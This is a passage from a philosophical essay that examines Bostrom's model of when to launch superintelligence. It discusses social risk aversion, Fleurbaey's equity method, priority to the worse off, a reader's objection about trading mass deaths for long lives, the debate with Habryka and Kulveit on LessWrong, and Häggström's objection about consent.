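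The mathematics is the same as for an individual with an uncertain lifespan, with generations in place of years. If society has exponential utility over total welfare, it discounts later generations at a constant rate, in addition to discounting for the risk of extinction. So catastrophe aversion makes early extinction look worse but also reduces the value of a very long future, and the first effect need not outweigh the second. The form of the function can also matter for policy. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean et al.) cites a 2015 study in which the way risk aversion entered the model strongly affected how much climate mitigation was worthwhile when there was a risk of collapse.

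### The case for a shared fate

Fleurbaey instead calculates the equally distributed equivalent in each possible outcome and then takes its expected value. This method follows people's own attitude to risk when they will all fare equally whatever happens, but it counts inequality against an option when some will do well and others badly, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

He chooses this method after rejecting two simpler ones. The first gives extra weight to people with poor prospects but ignores inequality in the final outcomes. Suppose climate change will either ruin the tropics and benefit the far north and south, or do the reverse. If each person's average prospects stay the same, climate change counts as harmless under this method, although both outcomes are much worse than having no climate change. The second method applies a concave function to each person's final welfare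 and adds up the results. It makes society more cautious than its members even when they all share the same fate. It also can't distinguish shared risks from opposed ones, because it too is a sum over individuals.

The choice between these approaches affects the launch date more than individual curvature does. With no discounting or improvement in quality, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, applying a γ of 0.26 to the average life lowers the threshold from 18.6 to 14.2 percent for a launch about a year from now. Fleurbaey's method with the same curvature raises it to about 23.5 percent, even if people value every year of their own lives equally. This is because people who die during the wait miss out while others live for centuries, whereas a catastrophe leaves no survivors who do better.

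But his method has a serious drawback. Suppose Ann can keep 2 units of welfare or take an even chance of 4 or nothing, while Bob has 2 units whatever she does. If Ann is indifferent between her options, it is hard to see why Bob's presence should matter. With the square-root version, however, the equally distributed equivalent is 2 if she refuses the gamble and averages 1.71 if she accepts, because either outcome of the gamble leaves her and Bob unequal. The size of this loss also depends on Bob's welfare.

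If the population includes past generations, a decision about superintelligence may depend on how long people lived in the Middle Ages. We could count only people who are alive now or will live later, but then the evaluation would change as people died. Fleurbaey regards that inconsistency as a deep failure of rationality.

He also shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Suppose society must follow a group's unanimous preference whenever a risk falls equally on its members and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. Suppose also that society may not reject an option that turns out better in every possible state of the world. Society must then use a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. This sum treats unaffected people and the dead correctly, but, as with Ann and Bob, it does not distinguish shared from separate deaths.

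### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom also discusses departing from a simple sum by giving priority to people who are worse off. He distinguishes this from diminishing utility with the example of a poor person and a rich person, either of whom could receive $100. The poor person will usually benefit more because money has diminishing utility. But if the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, both might benefit equally. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would still prefer the poor person to have the money.

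The same two steps apply to years of life. If individual utility is proportional to x^0.74, and society takes the square root of each person's utility before adding up the results, a life of x years counts for x^0.37. The exponent 0.74 describes how people value their own lives, so their choices between gambles can provide evidence about it. The square root is a moral judgement about whose benefits matter more, and no experiment on people's attitudes to their own lifespans can measure it.

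Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the sick also have less chance of surviving until the odds improve. Although people in poor countries are younger on average, Bostrom notes that their average remaining life expectancy is still lower than in rich countries, which strengthens the argument.

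He doesn't calculate how large the effect is. An example shows what it would take to change the decision. Suppose one person in ten is 80 and has a 50 percent chance of surviving another decade, while the other nine are 30 and have a 99 percent chance. Launching now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and ten years of research would cut that risk to 7 percent.

If they launch now, everyone has an 80 percent chance of the long life that follows success. If they wait, the chance falls to 47 percent for the 80-year-old and rises to 92 percent for each 30-year-old. The 80-year-old loses more than any one 30-year-old gains, but there are nine 30-year-olds. Leaving aside the years before the launch, his interests would have to count about 3.25 times as much as each of theirs to justify launching now.

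### Years left, years lived and total lifespan

Whether the old person gets that much extra weight depends on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers measuring this by years remaining, years already lived or total lifespan. Suppose ordinary medical progress lets the 80-year-old expect to live to 90 and the 30-year-olds to 95. The table makes each person's weight inversely proportional to their years on the given measure, a fairly strong form of priority.

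| Basis for priority | 80-year-old | 30-year-old | Weight of the old person relative to a young one | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | 10 | 65 | 6.5 | Launch now |
| Years already lived | 80 | 30 | 0.375 | Wait |
| Total lifespan | 90 | 95 | 1.06 | Wait |

Only the first ranking changes the decision, and only if the priority is strong. If weights were inversely proportional to the square root of the years remaining, the old person's interests would count 2.5 times as much, but waiting would still be better.

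Bostrom rejects the second ranking with an example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose, which would let either of them live to 50. Ranking by years lived gives the 10-year-old the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible because both patients can expect the same lifespan. Ranking by total lifespan makes their claims equal. Ranking by years remaining favours the 20-year-old, who has ten years left instead of twenty, and Bostrom thinks that could be right.

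He expects total lifespan to favour an earlier launch in rich countries too, since people aged about 80 have the shortest total life expectancy there. Centenarians have already outlived most people, while the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. But the effect is slight when lifespans differ by only a few years, as in the table. In poor countries the direction of the effect isn't clear, because many children die in infancy.

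All these rankings compare people by how they can expect to fare without superintelligence. We could also rank them by how their lives actually turn out. Someone who dies at 30 in a failed launch is among the worst off, while an 80-year-old who dies waiting has lived much longer. If we take the logarithm of each person's total lifespan in every outcome and average the results, the old person's interests would have to count nearly five times as much as a young person's to justify launching now. On this ranking, priority to the worse off strengthens the case for waiting in this example, although both versions favour people with less life.

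### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader objected that the simplest model would then endorse killing 97 percent of people for certain if the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person, compared with 40 without a launch. The reader thought almost everyone would find this deal horrifying.

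But the reader argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should consider a 97 percent chance that everyone dies even worse. If 3 percent of people survived, some 240 million people could have children and carry on much of what we value. So anyone who refuses the first deal should also refuse the second. The argument also applies at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the undiscounted linear model is when the risk reaches 32 percent, which in the model is equivalent to killing nearly a third of humanity.

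Bostrom replied that the simplest model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, since the model ignores distribution and diminishing utility. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. A lottery would give people equal chances but extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

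Diminishing utility doesn't answer this objection. It can justify rejecting both deals, but not preferring one to the other, because each person has the same 3 percent chance of a long life in both. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also weaker than it looks. People who launch a system that they believe has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone are imposing that risk on others, not just allowing them to die.

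The appeal to equality is more successful. With Fleurbaey's method and a γ of 0.26, killing 97 percent of people at random is equivalent to leaving everyone with about 12 years. A 97 percent risk that everyone dies is equivalent to leaving everyone with 42 years, because everyone shares the same fate. Someone who cares about equal outcomes can therefore refuse to kill 97 percent of people and still accept the shared risk, as long as they give no weight to future generations.

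But if equality matters in this way, the footnote is wrong to treat the chance that everyone dies and the share of people who die as interchangeable. Averaging random deaths at launch into life expectancy, as Bostrom's timing model does with deaths during the wait, reverses the ranking. With this averaging and a γ of 0.26, a launch that killed a random 97 percent of people would be acceptable, but one with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone would not.

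### Caring about what happens to humanity

Kulveit also said that QALYs leave out people's wish for their children to have happy lives and their own wish to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for family can also favor an earlier launch, since grandchildren may want one for their grandparents' sake. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world, since most technology is already a mystery to its users.

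Bostrom's answer about families is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to the wish that humanity should continue. Nobody has an opposite wish that would cancel it out. He acknowledged that analyzing this wish belongs with the impersonal perspective, which he had set aside.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that setting future people aside made the exercise nearly useless. He compared the person-affecting view to the attitude of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid his own death. He argued that, by that view, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. He also objected that the paper often omits the condition its conclusions depend on, as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

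Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and may even burden future generations through public debt. A focus on existing citizens is therefore closer to actual policy than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. He added that philosophers often work out the implications of a view they don't fully accept, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view.

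Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding extinction. He was confident that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive had happy lives. Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about extinction in the most straightforward way did not find it uniquely bad, though they could still have found it very bad.

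Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a weak concern for the future can change the launch date. People can value future generations less than themselves and still be willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them, which can lengthen the wait from months to years. Habryka and Kulveit also worried that others would quote the results without the assumptions, and Bostrom called this plausible when Kulveit predicted it.

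### Whether people would have to agree

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95 percent risk of death on people for their own good, even if one argues that they are confused about their own interests.

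His guess about what people would say is no better supported than Bostrom's guess about the coin flip. If it's right, it is also evidence against the utility functions in the model, since anyone whose utility is a power function with one of Bostrom's values of γ would accept a 1 percent risk for so large a gain. But people might refuse for other reasons, such as concern for their descendants or disbelief that anyone could live so long.

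Majority consent would not protect everyone, however. In the example with the 80-year-old, the group would vote nine to one to wait, even if the old person had far more at stake. A majority that favoured launching could likewise impose a risk of death on people who had good reason to refuse.

The people who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. But the lack of consent is a stronger objection to launching than to delaying, because a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to leave her alone. A harder case is a dying patient who asks for the operation and is refused. An 80-year-old who wants an early launch is in a similar position, except that the operation he wants would also be performed on everyone else.
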